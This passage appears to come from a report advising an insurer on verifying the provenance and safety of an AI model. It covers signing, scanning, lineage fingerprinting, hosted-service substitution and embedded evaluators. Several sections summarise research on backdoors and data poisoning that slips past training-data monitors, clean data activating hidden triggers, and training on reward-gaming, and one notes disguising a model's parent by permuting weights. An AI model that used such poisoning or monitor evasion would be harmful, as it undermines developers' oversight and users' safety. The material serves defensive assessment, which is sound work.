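A valid signature proves that someone with the publisher's private key signed exactly these files. If the publisher has kept the key secret, the adopter knows who released the model and that nobody has changed it since. Some publishers use certificates that expire quickly, which limits the damage from a stolen key.

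The signature does not prove that the developer trained the model honestly or that the model behaves safely. ProjectDiscovery could have signed its backdoored Qwen model, and the signature would have been valid.

Customers can also easily mistake a distributor's signature for the developer's. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, but NVIDIA made that signature, so it shows that NVIDIA released this copy. To check whether the weights are the ones Meta released, a customer would have to compare them with Meta's own files.

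If the insurer uses a compressed copy made by a volunteer, the original developer's signature does not cover it. The volunteer would have to sign the copy and name the model it was made from. Few volunteers who compress models are likely to have a reputation that gives others much reason to trust their signature.

Publishers can also sign claims about how they made a model or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it, but the claim may still be false or incomplete. Cursor, for instance, could have signed a true description of Composer 2's extra training without mentioning Kimi. Signed claims still help the adopter hold the publisher accountable, because the publisher can't easily deny having made them. When CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, the OpenSSF software could sign a model's files, but support for signed claims about provenance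 was still planned.

### From listing ingredients to testing them

Nathanson's team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory began with a detailed bill of materials and later built a scanner. In their first pilot, Smurf, they designed a bill with ten categories of information, but it took too much work to fill in by hand, and many entries relied on publisher statements that nobody could verify.

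In the second pilot, OPAL, the team tried the bill on the laboratory's internal AI platform and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the answers were unpublished or impossible to confirm. The team recommended recording a source and a level of confidence with each answer, accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and having separate questions for developers, who control the training, and for the organisations that run the models. All of this advice can be used without the rest of the framework.

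The third pilot produced the AI Risk Scanning framework, or AIRS, which the team published in November 2025. It replaces most of the questions with automated checks. The checks address 22 threats based on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The threats include poisoned training data, files that run malicious code, altered weights, hidden adapters, backdoors and leaks of personal data. AIRS has 41 fields in five categories:

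| Category | Fields | Of which mandatory | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and release integrity | 10 | 5 | Version, licence, file hashes, signature |
| Packaging and serialisation safety | 10 | 3 | Scan for file formats that can run code, record of blocked files |
| Structure and adapters | 8 | 0 | Base model, compression method, attached adapters |
| Runtime probes | 8 | 0 | Tests for backdoors, contaminated data and jailbreaks |
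| Evaluation and disclosure | 5 | 0 | Benchmark results, cut-off date of the training data |

All eight mandatory fields concern the model's identity or the safety of its files. A model can therefore meet the minimum requirements without a named parent or a backdoor test, which AIRS only recommends. The framework has no field for training datasets, teacher models or reward models because it collects only what somebody can verify, so it can't replace the bill of materials that the insurer needs from its supplier.

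The team tried AIRS on a compressed version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. As intended, the file checks accepted a genuine file, blocked one in a format that can run code, and rejected a copy with a single altered byte. These tests are simple and have a clear right answer, and any adopter can run similar ones.

The probe for contaminated training data was much less reliable. It measures the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, which tends to be higher for text the model saw in training. The probe gave a contaminated example a more suspicious score than a clean one with probability 0.646 in the contaminated condition and 0.512 in the control. Guessing would give 0.5.

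At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples, the probe caught 50% of the contaminated ones. But the control figure at that threshold was 26.7%, when guessing would give about 5%. With a sample of only 30, such numbers are mostly noise. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using the probes to decide which models need a closer look, and advise against approving models with them.

AIRS also leaves out the deployment setting, including tools, document retrieval, agents and most details of how an organisation runs the model. It covers only the model's own files and its behaviour in isolated tests. The insurer's scan of Chimera could therefore find no problems even if the model followed instructions hidden in claims letters and had permission to make payments. Nathanson's team also reject a single risk score because it would be misleading across different uses.

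### Training data that passes inspection

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that screening of training data deserves less confidence than an adopter might expect, even when the supplier signs the model, publishes a full bill of materials and shows that it screened all the data.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those that Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

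The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker. An outside attacker usually can't practise against a developer's private monitor, and Anthropic describes screening as one of several defences. The attack therefore shows that screening can fail, but doesn't estimate how often. The result matters most where an attacker can obtain the screening tool, for example because a supplier uses a public one.

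Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that harmless data can make poisoned data more effective, a problem that better screening of individual examples may not solve. In their main experiment, they instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

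Next they added 100,000 harmless number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. Adding these lists made the name Michael work as a trigger. The student trained on this mixture replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

The extra training did not cause the effect. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists with no clean ones produced at most 4%. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed all the names.

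The explanation they propose is fairly intuitive. If every training example contains both the number task and the name Michael, the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to pick the task. Clean examples show the same task without German, so the name becomes the better explanation. In a simple statistical model, the share of the trait that the student learns is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q × n₂))

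Here n₁ is the number of poisoned examples, n₂ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76. This is close to the measured 72%, but the values are only illustrative, so the match is weak evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes work without any clean data.

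In a more worrying version, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a model gaming the rules used to grade its work, all under a system prompt that asked for this. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When they made up only 20% of a training set of the same size, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%, so a routine safety test would have found almost nothing.

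These experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data fairly closely for the effect to appear. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated it. But such resemblance is normal in practice, because a developer who trains a model for one task tends to collect many examples of that task.

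An auditor therefore can't test a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on that batch alone. The auditor also needs to know which datasets the developer mixed and in what proportions, so a bill of materials that lists datasets separately is not enough. The researchers suggest removing features that reveal where each example came from, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from several sources, but they have not tested this.

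Adopters who do their own fine-tuning could activate a backdoor themselves. If the insurer bought 5,000 example summaries, found them harmless in a trial and then added 100,000 clean summaries of its own, the added data might activate a backdoor that the trial could not have revealed. The insurer should test the model again after the final training run, using any names, templates or system prompts that appear in the purchased examples but not in its own.

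## How can ancestry be inferred when records are missing?

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count by Horwitz and colleagues that found no documented parentage for more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face. An adopter who has such a model's files can still compare a fingerprint of its weights or behaviour with fingerprints of models whose history is known.

A fingerprint can be hard to interpret, as a dispute in July 2025 showed. An anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely the attention weights vary in each layer. The measurements had a correlation of 0.927. People argued about that number for days, until somebody compared it with the usual result for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived Pangu from Qwen. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

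### Why weights reveal a parent

Two separate training runs end with very different weights even if the design is the same, whereas fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. To detect this, an assessor can take weights from the same positions in two models and calculate their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the two lists of weights, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A result near 1 means the lists are almost the same apart from scale, and a result near 0 means they have nothing in common. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape, a gap too wide to be a plausible coincidence.

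The tool modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters, instead of the full 15 gigabytes or so, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. A test of the tool covered 15 models whose developers had documented the parents, and compared each with eight candidates. The tool identified the right parent in all 13 related pairs and raised no false alarms on the 107 unrelated ones. By the 3/n rule, the false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. It could also be higher, because the pairs came from only 15 models and so were not independent.

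### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

The Model Provenance Kit, a free program from Cisco, compares two models with each other or one model with a database of about 150 base models. It starts with the architecture recorded in each model's configuration file, such as the number and size of the layers. It also compares the tokenizers, but only as background, because unrelated models often share one. For example, StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer but have no weights in common.

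The kit then takes five measurements from the weights:

- **Relations between tokens.** A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The kit measures how similar selected embeddings are to one another within each model, then compares the two patterns.
- **Embedding lengths.** The distribution of these lengths partly reflects how often each word appeared in the training data.
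- **Normalisation layers.** These small layers rescale numbers as they pass through the model, and fine-tuning barely changes them.
- **Layer energy.** This is the overall size of the weights in each layer, from the first layer to the last.
- **Weight values.** The kit compares a sample of corresponding layers directly.

A weighted average of the five gives an identity score. If the kit can't calculate one of them, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the rest.

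Cisco tested the toolkit on 55 pairs of related models and 56 unrelated pairs, and it got four wrong. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which means the toolkit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers. That explains the missed pairs better than the false match. Cisco also used these 111 pairs to set the weight of each measurement, so the toolkit will probably make more errors on new models.

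At a rate of one false match in 56, comparing a model with 150 base models would produce two or three false matches. The real number is probably lower, because Cisco chose difficult pairs and the kit skips models of very different sizes. Still, an adopter that scans every model it runs should expect some false matches.

The kit's verdict can also be misleading. According to Cisco's documentation for version 1.0.0, two models with closely matching architectures get the verdict "Confirmed Match" whatever their weights. Yet Cisco explains that a configuration file can't show whether somebody copied the weights, so an adopter should rely on the identity score and ignore a verdict based on architecture alone.

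### Fingerprints from behaviour

A behavioural fingerprint records how a model responds to chosen inputs. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists several kinds of response that researchers use, including fixed phrases, the distribution of answers and the steps of a model's reasoning. VAIL, which worked with Cisco on the August 2026 study, uses something more mathematical:

1. VAIL feeds the same fixed tokens into every model.
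2. It records the logits, which are the scores the model gives to each possible next token.
3. From the logits, it extracts a linear approximation of the model's mapping from inputs to outputs. The real mapping is far more complicated, but a linear one can be written as a matrix, or table of numbers.
4. It calculates the matrix's eigenvalues. If a matrix A only stretches or shrinks a particular vector v, so that Av = λv, the factor λ is an eigenvalue.
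5. It lists the magnitudes of the eigenvalues, and this list is the fingerprint. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

Chang and colleagues don't explain how VAIL calculates the approximation, so outsiders can't check this method as easily as Cisco's open-source kit. VAIL's method can, however, detect influences that leave no trace of a parent in the weights, such as training on another model's answers. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of descent.

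### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

Chang and colleagues used both methods to test whether ancestry remains detectable after a second company has trained a model further and released it under its own name. NVIDIA's Nemotron models suit this test because NVIDIA documents which ones it built from Alibaba's Qwen weights, which from Meta's Llama weights and which from its own. The researchers grouped the models by documented origin and checked whether the fingerprints matched these groups.

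Cisco's catalogue contained 184 models and VAIL's 1,159. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in the catalogue, 15 in Cisco's and 100 in VAIL's, which is about 8% of each. They call this group the model's neighbourhood. They then calculated how over-represented Qwen models were in it:

enrichment = Qwen's share of the neighbourhood / Qwen's share of the catalogue

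Under Cisco's method, Qwen models made up 20.9% of the neighbourhoods of Qwen-based Nemotron models but 12.0% of the catalogue, an enrichment of 1.74 (20.9 / 12.0). A neighbourhood of 15 therefore contained about 3.1 Qwen models on average, compared with the 1.8 expected from their share of the catalogue.

| Models | Qwen enrichment, Cisco (95% interval) | Qwen enrichment, VAIL (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
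| All Nemotron models | 1.27 (0.99 to 1.56) | 1.46 (1.15 to 1.76) |
| Qwen-based Nemotron models | 1.74 (1.46 to 2.02) | 1.89 (1.53 to 2.24) |
| Google's models | 0.81 (0.40 to 1.21) | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.14) |
| Meta's models | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.28) |

The result for Qwen-based models is clear under both methods. For all Nemotron models together, Cisco's interval includes 1, which is compatible with no enrichment. The Google and Meta models have no documented Qwen ancestors, and Qwen was not over-represented around them. This makes it unlikely that Qwen models simply resemble all models.

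The intervals are probably too narrow. They show how much the result would vary with a different selection of reference models, but do not account for uncertainty about the catalogue, the size of the neighbourhood or the accuracy of NVIDIA's documentation. Many of the models are also closely related. For example, four of VAIL's 27 Qwen-based models are different sizes of OpenReasoning-Nemotron.

The researchers also compared the three groups of Nemotron models:

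| Documented weights | Average Qwen share, Cisco (range) | Average Qwen share, VAIL (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7% to 33%) | 28.1% (0% to 54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7% to 33%) | 20.4% (1% to 38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0% to 0%) | 3.9% (0% to 18%) |

Both methods put the groups in the same order. To check whether this could be luck, the researchers shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times. With Cisco's data, no shuffle produced an ordering as strong as the real one, and with VAIL's data only one did.

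The averages are much more informative than any single model's result. Under Cisco's method, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for Qwen-based models and for those with NVIDIA's own weights, so an adopter who measured a share of 20% couldn't tell which group the model belonged to. The study shows that fingerprints contain information about ancestry, but it doesn't measure how often they would be wrong about a single model.

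The two methods give different results for the models with NVIDIA's own weights. Cisco's enrichment is 0.99, meaning Qwen models are about as common around them as in the catalogue, while VAIL's is 1.37. One possible reason is that NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data. This could make a model behave more like Qwen without sharing any of its weights, so VAIL's method would detect the influence and Cisco's would not. This is plausible, but the groups contain only nine and ten models, and the catalogues and methods also differ. A better test would be to train two copies of an NVIDIA model, only one of them on text generated by Qwen, and see whether VAIL's score rises for that copy alone.

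### Similar models that are not related

Shared training data can make two models at least as similar as parent and child. Wu, Zhao and Chen (*TokenPrint*, 2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and compared the 20 tokens each model ranked as most likely to come next. Their similarity score is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 20 that share ten tokens contain 30 different tokens in total, so they score 10/30, or 0.33.

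Pythia models of different sizes, trained separately on identical data, scored 0.48 on average. Models fine-tuned from a known base scored 0.39 against that base, and models with no documented relationship scored 0.22. Each of the first two groups had only three pairs, and the gap between them almost disappeared (0.35 and 0.33) after a correction for shared vocabulary. But the effect of shared data also appeared across developers. Cerebras trained its own models on the same text with a different tokenizer, and they scored 0.35 against Pythia after the correction, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models.

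A shared teacher may have a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues looked for the parent of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model, the closest match was another of DeepSeek's R1 distillations, built on a different Qwen base. The true parent ranked in the top two for all five distilled models they tested, but first for only one. The method identifies a model's family well but its parent much less reliably.

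Shared tokenizers seem to matter less. In a deliberate comparison of answers to different prompts, models with the same tokenizer scored 0.089 and the others 0.054. A shared architecture can also mislead, especially if a tool treats it as proof of common ancestry, as Cisco's kit sometimes does.

For these reasons, Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution does not accept similarity alone as proof that one model descends from another. It requires at least one of the following:

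- official documentation that names the parent and the method;
- verification of the files, by matching hashes, comparing the models layer by layer or repeating the derivation;
- an authoritative outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited.

The boundary is not completely sharp, because a layer-by-layer comparison also measures similarity. The strength of the evidence varies a lot. A cosine similarity of 0.998 is close to proof that two models share weights, while a few extra Qwen models in a neighbourhood are only a reason to ask the supplier about Qwen.

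### Telling the parent from the child

Even a near-perfect match between two models' weights doesn't show which came first, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Two models fine-tuned from the same unpublished parent would also match, even though neither descends from the other. Release dates help establish the order, but a company can train a model long before publishing it.

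*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers ancestry from the probabilities that models assign to text. Fine-tuning raises a model's probabilities for the text it learned from, and models later fine-tuned from it (its children) inherit some of this increase. Suppose model A gives unusually high probabilities to a set of mathematics problems, and model B does so for both those problems and a set of legal documents. B is then more likely to be A's child than its parent. On 25 artificial family trees, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time. The method doesn't need the models' weights, but the 74% result depended on having the actual fine-tuning examples, which an adopter rarely has.

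Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, propose a more elaborate test. They start from the idea that the knowledge a child keeps, combined with the knowledge that fine-tuning changed, should add up to what the parent knew. The test has four steps:

1. The assessor obtains the weights of the suspected parent and child, and the initial weights from which the parent's training began.
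2. The assessor builds an artificial third model, whose weights are initial weights + parent's weights − child's weights. If the child really came from the parent, this equals the initial model with the effect of the fine-tuning reversed.
3. All three models answer the same questions, and software converts the answers into lists of numbers.
4. A small neural network, trained on known parents and children, combines the lists for the child and the artificial model. If the result closely resembles the parent's list, the assessor concludes that the child descends from the parent.

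For models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, the test recognised 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. An earlier method, Neural Phylogeny, recognised 80% and wrongly accepted 33%. In families of image classifiers, the scores also fell as the relationship became more distant, from around 0.83 to 0.88 for parent and child, to around 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparent and grandchild, and mostly below 0.20 for unrelated models.

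The test suits a developer who suspects someone of copying its model, because the developer can supply the initial weights and suitable questions, but an adopter usually can't supply them. Because Meta's initial weights for Llama weren't available, Shang and colleagues used the finished Llama-3.1-8B as the starting point and treated its fine-tuned versions as the parents. An adopter could do the same if the shared base model is public.

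### Merging, pruning, distillation and disguise

| Method | Access needed | Reported accuracy | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Kit | Both models' weights, or one model and the database | 107 of 111 pairs correct | Major changes to the design or vocabulary |
| modelDNA | Samples of both models' weights | 13 of 13 parents found, no false alarms on 107 pairs | Distillation, added or removed layers |
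| TokenPrint | Internal states, or the most likely output tokens | True parent in the top two for five of five models | Shared data, close relatives |
| Fine-tuning trajectory | Both models' weights, initial weights, suitable questions | 97% to 99% of relationships found, 1% to 3% false positives | Heavy pruning, distillation |
| Lineage trees from probabilities | Probabilities for chosen texts, ideally the fine-tuning data | 74% of parents correct | Obtaining the right texts |

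These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which method is best. The tests also use different definitions of related models. The Constitution counts distillation as descent, while *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven methods, counts distilled models as unrelated. A tool that linked a student model to its teacher would be right in one test and wrong in the other.

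Merging is easier to detect than it sounds. Merging roughly averages the parents' weights, and the same average holds for samples taken from matching positions. An assessor can work backwards to the proportions, but the parents are usually so similar that a direct calculation gives meaningless results. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by subtracting the shared base model from everything:

merged − base ≈ b₁ × (parent 1 − base) + b₂ × (parent 2 − base)

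Only the changes from each parent's fine-tuning remain on the right, and these usually have little in common. For one merged model, the recovered proportions were within 0.011 of the published ones. The insurer could use this approach to check TNG's account of Chimera, but it would be a hard case because two of Chimera's parents, R1 and R1-0528, are versions of the same model. If their changes are too similar, modelDNA warns that it can't reliably estimate their separate proportions.

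Pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller, gradually weakens the fingerprint. Shang and colleagues' test became much less accurate on language models as they pruned more weights, though removing half the weights also seriously damaged the models. Quantisation weakens the fingerprint less. With TokenPrint, 4-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85 against their originals. However, a Qwen base model and its fine-tuned version, the two most similar distinct models in the collection, scored 0.81, so TokenPrint can barely distinguish a compressed copy from a close relative.

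Distillation is the largest gap, because the student gets new weights and a weight fingerprint can't reveal the teacher. Shang and colleagues tried to get round this by distilling the suspect back into a model with the original design, then testing that model. They tried this only on image classifiers. The original was 89.9% accurate. The test detected the relationship 76% of the time for a student with 65.4% accuracy, but only 36% of the time for one with 48.6% accuracy. Even the 76% rate means missing about one case in four, though they describe it as almost perfect.

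Somebody can also hide a model's parent by reordering the neurons in a layer and adjusting the next layer to match. The model's answers stay the same, but its weights change position, so a direct comparison with the parent's weights shows little similarity. *SELF* (2025) points out that this defeats some earlier fingerprinting methods.

Singular values are harder to disguise. They measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and reordering or rotating the matrix doesn't change them. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reduces each layer to a single number. If pᵢ is one singular value's share of their total, the number is:

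f = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The number f is roughly how many directions matter in that layer. If there are four equal singular values, f is 4, and if one is far larger than the rest, f is close to 1. The fingerprint is based on the sequence of these numbers from the first layer to the last.

If two models have very similar singular values but their weights don't match position by position, someone may have deliberately rearranged one model's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir report this pattern as an anomaly. They also warn that attackers have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. Failing to find a model's parent is therefore weak evidence that the model is independent when the supplier has a reason to hide its ancestry.

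### What ancestry implies about inherited flaws

Knowing a model's parent isn't enough to tell whether the model has the parent's flaws. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, describe earlier formal work on inexact copies of computer programs, in which a copy violates any safety property the original violates, but may also violate properties the original satisfies. They add that machine learning needs weaker versions of such rules, because its systems don't behave deterministically.

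The fine-tuning experiments suggest that the first half is too strict for language models, since ordinary training removed some simple backdoors. The second half is better supported, because later changes can weaken a model's safeguards. The insurer should therefore not count a parent's good results as results for the child.

Ancestry is most useful when an upstream model turns out to have a backdoor or another serious flaw. Cisco recommends using it then to decide which models to review. Fingerprints can identify relatives whose suppliers left the parent out of the insurer's bills of materials. The bills can identify models trained on the flawed model's answers, which a weight fingerprint would miss.

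A close match to a trusted model is no evidence that a file is safe. Attacks such as BadEngram and Lazarus change so few weights that the altered model could match the original almost perfectly on a fingerprint designed to tolerate fine-tuning. The insurer still has to check the hashes.

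## What if the model is available only as a hosted service?

An organisation that uses a model through a hosted service has no model files to hash, scan or fingerprint. It can still test the model's answers and monitor its own system, but it depends on the provider, or on outsiders the provider has given access, for almost all information about the model's origins.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an assessor sends prompts and sees the outputs. With grey-box access, the assessor also sees some internal values, such as the logits. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development records. Customers of a hosted model usually have black-box access. An organisation that downloads open weights has some of what white-box access includes.

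Under an intermediate arrangement called managed inference, a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines for customers. The insurer could use Chimera this way.

| | Developer's own service | Managed inference | Own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the insurer check files and lineage? | No, if the weights are closed | Yes for the published weights, but not for the copy the provider runs | Yes |
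| Who can change or withdraw the model? | The developer | The hosting company | The insurer |
| Who receives the claims letters? | The developer | The hosting company | Nobody else |
| Who supplies filters and security? | Mostly the developer | Depends on the contract | The insurer |
| Does anyone indemnify the insurer? | Often, within limits | Depends on the contract | Usually not |

The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* warns that organisations running open-weight models themselves may have no indemnity (a promise to cover their losses) for outputs that infringe copyright or are harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. They also have to handle access controls, monitoring, content safeguards and security fixes. An insurer without the staff for this work could easily be safer with a hosted model, even though it can't inspect it.

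### Documents in place of inspection

A system card covers a model's abilities and safety tests, but the developer decides what to include. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's cards, Mowshowitz remarks that the card lacks many things found in Anthropic's. If a card contains no hijacking test, the insurer should record the hijacking rate as unknown and measure it.

The card may also describe a system that differs from the product. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Test results for the model without safeguards would give a Fable customer little information about which requests the service blocks. The insurer therefore needs to find out which version the developer tested and whether the safeguards were on.

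The EU's AI Act gives some customers a right to more. Developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. It has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. An annex to the Act sets the minimum content, which includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the acceptable-use policy;
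- the release date, architecture and number of parameters;
- the technical requirements for integrating the model;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated them.

An insurer that connects a model to its claims software would probably qualify, but one whose clerks paste letters into a public chat page probably would not. The annex does not require developers to disclose parent or teacher models, so a developer could comply and still omit the kind of fact that Cursor left out about Kimi. Developers may also protect trade secrets.

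Cooley notes that the Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of these duties, although they must still publish a summary of their training content. A customer of a closed service may therefore have a right to documents that someone who downloads an open model has no right to see. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

The contract can fill some of the remaining gaps. The insurer should ask for version pinning, a commitment to keep serving one dated version of the model until an agreed date, and for enough notice of any change to run the old and new versions side by side. The contract should define "change" broadly, because a provider can alter the service without retraining the model, by compressing its weights, adding a filter, editing a hidden prompt or sending some requests to another model. A pinned version may keep flaws that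 a newer one fixes, so the contract should allow urgent security changes with immediate notice.

### Assessors inside the developer

Outside assessors can check some of what customers can't. Until recently, many of them tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses harm during a developer's internal use, as well as risks that depend on the company's procedures. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument fits the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened well before a final version of the model existed.

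The terms could also be restrictive. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026, in Chinese)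 that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

METR published its first results under this arrangement three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

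A companion paper is better evidence that such access can produce disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research and Transluce describe their own parts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

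| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
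| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

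Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" that month, and critics say the company has not delivered it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

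These assessments mostly concern training, internal use and catastrophic risk, which limits their value to the insurer more than the redactions do. If Apollo finds no sign that a model undermines OpenAI's control, the insurer gets some reassurance about hidden aims, which it could hardly test for, but no evidence about hijacking.

### Is the provider serving the model it names?

An assessment doesn't help a customer who receives a different model from the one assessed. A hosting company saves money if it serves a smaller or more compressed model, and an intermediary may route requests to whichever model is cheapest. Asking the model its name proves little, because the answer depends on its training text and hidden prompt.

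The simplest check is to ask the same set of questions again and compare the scores, but this detects only large differences. Suppose the genuine model answers 80% correctly and the substitute 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the insurer would have to put about 2,900 questions to each model.

Comparing whole answers uses more of the information. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights on its own machine, and collects several answers from each. It then measures how similar the answers are and calculates:

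D = (average similarity between two reference answers) + (average similarity between two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference answer and a service answer)

If both sets of answers come from the same model with the same settings, D should be close to 0. To find out how large D can become by chance, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two sets many times, and recalculate D each time.

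Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median detection rate across the alterations they tried was 77.4%. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those produced by Meta's published weights. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would account for only one or two of these.

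Those 11 providers were not necessarily dishonest, since compression, a hidden prompt or a bug in the serving software would also change the distribution. But their customers were still getting something other than the published model, and a safety test on Meta's weights might not have applied to what they received.

Cai, Shi and colleagues compared several methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) and found that those relying only on text were weak against subtle or deliberately evasive substitution. A provider could, for instance, use the cheaper model for only a share q of requests. The difference between the two distributions then shrinks in proportion to q, and the tester needs roughly 1/q² times as many answers, or about 100 times as many if the provider substitutes the model in one request in ten. A provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the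 genuine model, so the insurer should hide its tests among ordinary letters.

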